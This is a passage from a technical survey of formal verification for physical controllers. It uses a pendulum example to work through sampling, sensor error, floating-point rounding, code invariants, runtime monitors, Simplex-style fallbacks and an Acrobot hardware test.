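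The bound on d has to come from measurements. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) quantifies the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator as a function of state and input, and adds it to the model's equations. This gave smaller invariant sets for a pendulum and a small wheeled robot. Without the added term, the robot's controller violated its guarantee in the simulator.

### Sampling and delay

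A digital controller reads the state at intervals and holds the torque constant in between. This interval is part of the real system, unlike a simulator's time step. Between readings, the torque differs from −2θ − ω by the change in 2θ + ω since the last reading, and that difference acts as a disturbance.

On a set V ≤ c within the original ellipse, 2θ + ω changes at a rate of at most 3.68√c. At the edge of the set, V still falls under any disturbance below 0.35√c. Dividing the second bound by the first gives 0.096, so with a reading at least every 0.09 time units (29 milliseconds for a one-metre pendulum), V cannot exceed its earlier values and the pendulum still converges to upright. A computing delay also makes the measurement older, so the sampling period plus the delay has to stay below 0.09 time units.

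This bound is very conservative, since the linearised pendulum remains stable for any sampling period below ln 3, or about 1.10. The conservatism weakens the guarantee considerably when errors combine. With a sampling period of 0.05 and a disturbance torque of 0.1, the same argument guarantees only that the final lean is at most 32°, compared with 14.6° for continuous feedback.

A tighter proof adds two state variables, the held torque and a timer that resets to zero at each reading, much as the hybrid-system certificates described earlier do. The certificate can then account for the measurement's age, but the solver must search over four variables instead of two.

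Verdier and Mazo used another method in 2018. Their condition requires V to fall at every state that the system can reach during the hold, not just at the reading. They enclose those states with one step of Euler's method plus an error bound,

x + τ f(x, u) + ½τ²e,

where τ runs from 0 to the sampling period h and each component of e lies within a precomputed bound. On the pendulum's ellipse with h = 0.1, the angle stays within 0.015 of Euler's estimate and the speed within 0.007. Checking the condition involves five unknowns: the two states, τ and the two error components. Verdier and Mazo call the enclosure conservative but prefer its simple formula, which a solver can handle directly.

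### Sensor error

If the sensors misread the angle by a and the speed by b, the torque is off by −2a − b, which is again a disturbance. If an encoder has 4,096 steps per turn and the controller estimates speed by subtracting successive angles and dividing by h, rounding alone can put the speed estimate off by up to 0.0015/h. At h = 0.05 the total torque error is at most 0.032, and the certificate bounds the lean at 4.7°. At h = 0.005 the torque error can reach 0.31, and the bound on the lean grows to 45°.

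Sampling faster therefore reduces one error and increases the other. A filter can smooth the speed estimate, but its memory adds state variables to the closed loop. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses a theorem prover to show that a robot avoids collisions despite uncertain sensors and imperfect actuators.

### Floating-point arithmetic

Rounding in the controller's arithmetic is usually the smallest of these errors. Computing −2θ − ω in 64-bit arithmetic involves one rounding, because doubling is exact, and the error on the ellipse is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. In 32-bit arithmetic it is about 10⁻⁷. Rounding matters more when a formula divides by something close to zero or subtracts nearly equal large numbers.

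Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues (2026), in *HELIX*, carry a rounding bound all the way into a proof about compiled code. Their program decides whether a ground robot may continue driving. It answers "safe" only if the larger of the two coordinate distances to an obstacle exceeds

v²/(2b) + Wv/b + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + T(v + W)),

where v is the robot's speed, W the obstacle's top speed, b the braking rate, A the greatest acceleration and T the sampling period. A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with W = 1, b = 2, A = 1 and T = 0.05, needs 2.23 metres. An earlier proof in KeYmaera X had established that this formula is safe in exact arithmetic.

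For speeds up to 20 metres per second and positions within 5 kilometres of the origin, rounding changes the two sides of the comparison by at most 2 × 10⁻¹³ and 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ metres. The compiled program therefore adds the sum of these bounds, 1.11 × 10⁻¹² metres, to the distance it requires. Zaliva and colleagues prove in Coq that whenever the exact formula gives "unsafe", the program does too. The proof covers the translation to LLVM IR, a low-level code that an unverified compiler then turns into machine instructions.

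Reachability tools round too, as the first section explained, and *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses KeYmaera X to check one tool's results.

### Proving properties of the code

A controller with memory updates an internal state x at each cycle, for example with x = Ax + bu. Verification aims to show that x stays bounded however long the program runs. Bounding each variable separately tends to fail because the box formed by the bounds keeps growing, as in reachability analysis. *Using Ellipsoidal Domains to Analyze Control Systems Software* (Alegre, Feron and Pande, 2009) uses ellipsoids instead.

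Their method sorts the variables of a C program into states, parameters and array indices, and works out how each statement transforms an ellipsoid of possible states. For example, the assignment x = Ax turns an ellipsoid with matrix P into one with matrix APAᵀ. An ellipsoid that the whole loop maps into itself is an invariant. Applying the loop's effect repeatedly does not reach an invariant in finitely many steps, so the method finds one by solving a matrix equation, which for a linear controller is the discrete Lyapunov equation. The analysis leaves out the plant and floating-point rounding. It would prove nothing useful about the formula −2θ − ω, which has no memory.

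Khalife, Garoche and Farhood (2025), in *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code*, add the plant's equations to the program as ghost code, annotations that the compiler ignores but the verification tool Frama-C reads. Frama-C then has to prove that if the plant and controller states start a cycle in an ellipsoid, they also end it in the same ellipsoid. If δ is an unknown parameter with |δ| ≤ α and q = δp, then q² ≤ α²p², and the proof covers every q that satisfies this quadratic inequality. To cover rounding, the proof requires the exact result to land in a slightly smaller ellipsoid and allows for every possible rounding error in the control input.

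One of their examples is a hovercraft with four thrusters, six state variables and a position sensor that may be wrong by 0.2 metres. All 11 proof obligations passed. Nine took milliseconds and two took about 20 seconds each. The proof shows that the heading error stays below 14.3°, within the 30° range for which the simplified model is meant to hold, but it does not bound the error of that simplification. The method covers linear controllers and some whose coefficients vary with a measured parameter, so it would need to be extended to handle a nonlinear formula found by search. Khalife and colleagues also report that the solver can fail to prove obligations that are mathematically true.

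### Checking the model while the machine runs

A bound such as |d| ≤ 0.1 may stop being true when a bearing wears or someone hangs a weight on the pendulum. A runtime monitor detects this by checking whether each new measurement is one the verified model could have produced. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, which generates such monitors from a verified model and proves them correct. Checking only the safety property would detect the problem too late, because a collision may be unavoidable once two cars are too close.

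For the pendulum with readings every 0.1 time units, the speed should change between readings by 0.1(sin θ + u), plus or minus 0.01 for the disturbance and 0.007 for the movement during the step. Suppose the speed sensor is accurate to 0.015. This adds up to 0.03 of error to the difference between two readings, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm has to allow a deviation of 0.047. A disturbance torque of 0.8 could pass this test, although the certificate fails beyond 0.42. If the monitor adds up the deviations over ten readings, the sensor error counts only once and the largest average torque that can pass falls to 0.29, but detection takes ten times as long.

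*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) analyses monitors under sensor error and actuator disturbance, and proves what a fallback controller can recover from. If the monitor catches a wrong command before it reaches the actuators, replacing the command preserves the safety proof. A departure from the model shows up only after the physical effect has occurred, and the theorem then guarantees recovery only if the fallback had acted when the departure began.

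Monitors can also check the conditions of a stability proof directly. *Verification Framework for Control System Functionality of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2020) uses theorem provers to verify a nonlinear attitude controller for a quadcopter and monitors its stability conditions in flight.

### Fallback controllers

With a fallback, engineers can also run an unverified controller. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performing controller drives the machine until the state nears the edge of a region certified for a simpler controller, which then takes over.

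The pendulum can use u = −2θ − ω as the fallback for any searched formula. With torques up to 2, a disturbance of up to 0.1 and readings every 0.05 time units, V can rise by at most 0.46 between readings while the state is in the ellipse V ≤ 10/7. Switching to the fallback whenever a reading gives V above 0.96 therefore keeps the pendulum in the ellipse, whatever the searched formula does. The searched formula can use about two thirds of the ellipse's area, and the rest is a margin for the rise in V between readings.

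Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built such a system for a wheeled robot that follows a path. The fallback is a known path-tracking formula. Contraction analysis certifies a core region for this formula, and Taylor-model reachability adds states that provably reach the core. These computations run in advance for many small parameter ranges, and the robot assembles the region for its current situation as it drives. Deciding whether to switch takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

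The certified region comes from a model in which the robot reaches its commanded speed and turning rate instantly. Jäger and colleagues used a more realistic simulator to study how far ahead the switching rule has to predict. On the physical robot, the fallback protected a neural-network controller trained by imitation. This result comes from testing, because the proof covers only the simpler model.

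### A certified polynomial controller on hardware

Majumdar and colleagues tested a certified closed-form controller on a physical Acrobot, a double pendulum with a motor only at the elbow. Its task is to swing up and balance. The motor drives the elbow by friction and slips above 5 newton-metres, so the proof had to include the torque limit. They checked the decrease condition separately for the unsaturated formula and for each torque limit.

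They measured the Acrobot's parameters and replaced its equations with a third-degree Taylor polynomial. Sum-of-squares programs then found two controllers and their certificates. One controller balances the Acrobot with a cubic formula in its four state variables, and the other swings it up with a linear formula whose gains change over time. The swing-up certificate is a "funnel", a set V(x, t) ≤ r(t) around the planned motion that leads into the region where the balancing controller works. The search took 39 rounds of about two minutes each.

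The Acrobot swung up and balanced in all 30 trials from random starts inside the funnel. Towards the end of the swing, however, measured trajectories left the funnel, which the proof rules out for the model. All 100 simulated runs stayed inside. Majumdar and colleagues attribute the violations to slipping, other modelling errors and inaccurate speed estimates. They add that V is steep near the end, so small deviations change it a lot.

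The proof covered the polynomial model with continuous feedback. It checked the funnel at 105 moments rather than at every instant, and used a floating-point solver. The paper presents a robust condition with an unknown disturbance as an extension, but the funnel tested on the hardware did not include it. The evidence that the controller works on the hardware is therefore statistical. All 30 trials succeeded, which puts the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence for starting states drawn in the same way.

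Khalife and colleagues verified code for two controllers that had already run in the field, on a small unmanned aircraft and an underwater vehicle. They proved that each controller's internal state and outputs stay bounded, given inputs within ranges taken from field data. The proofs do not cover the vehicles' motion, so the evidence for its stability comes from the field tests and separate analysis. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) combines a safety proof of the robot's motion with a verified monitor and verified machine code, but the system was tested only in simulation.
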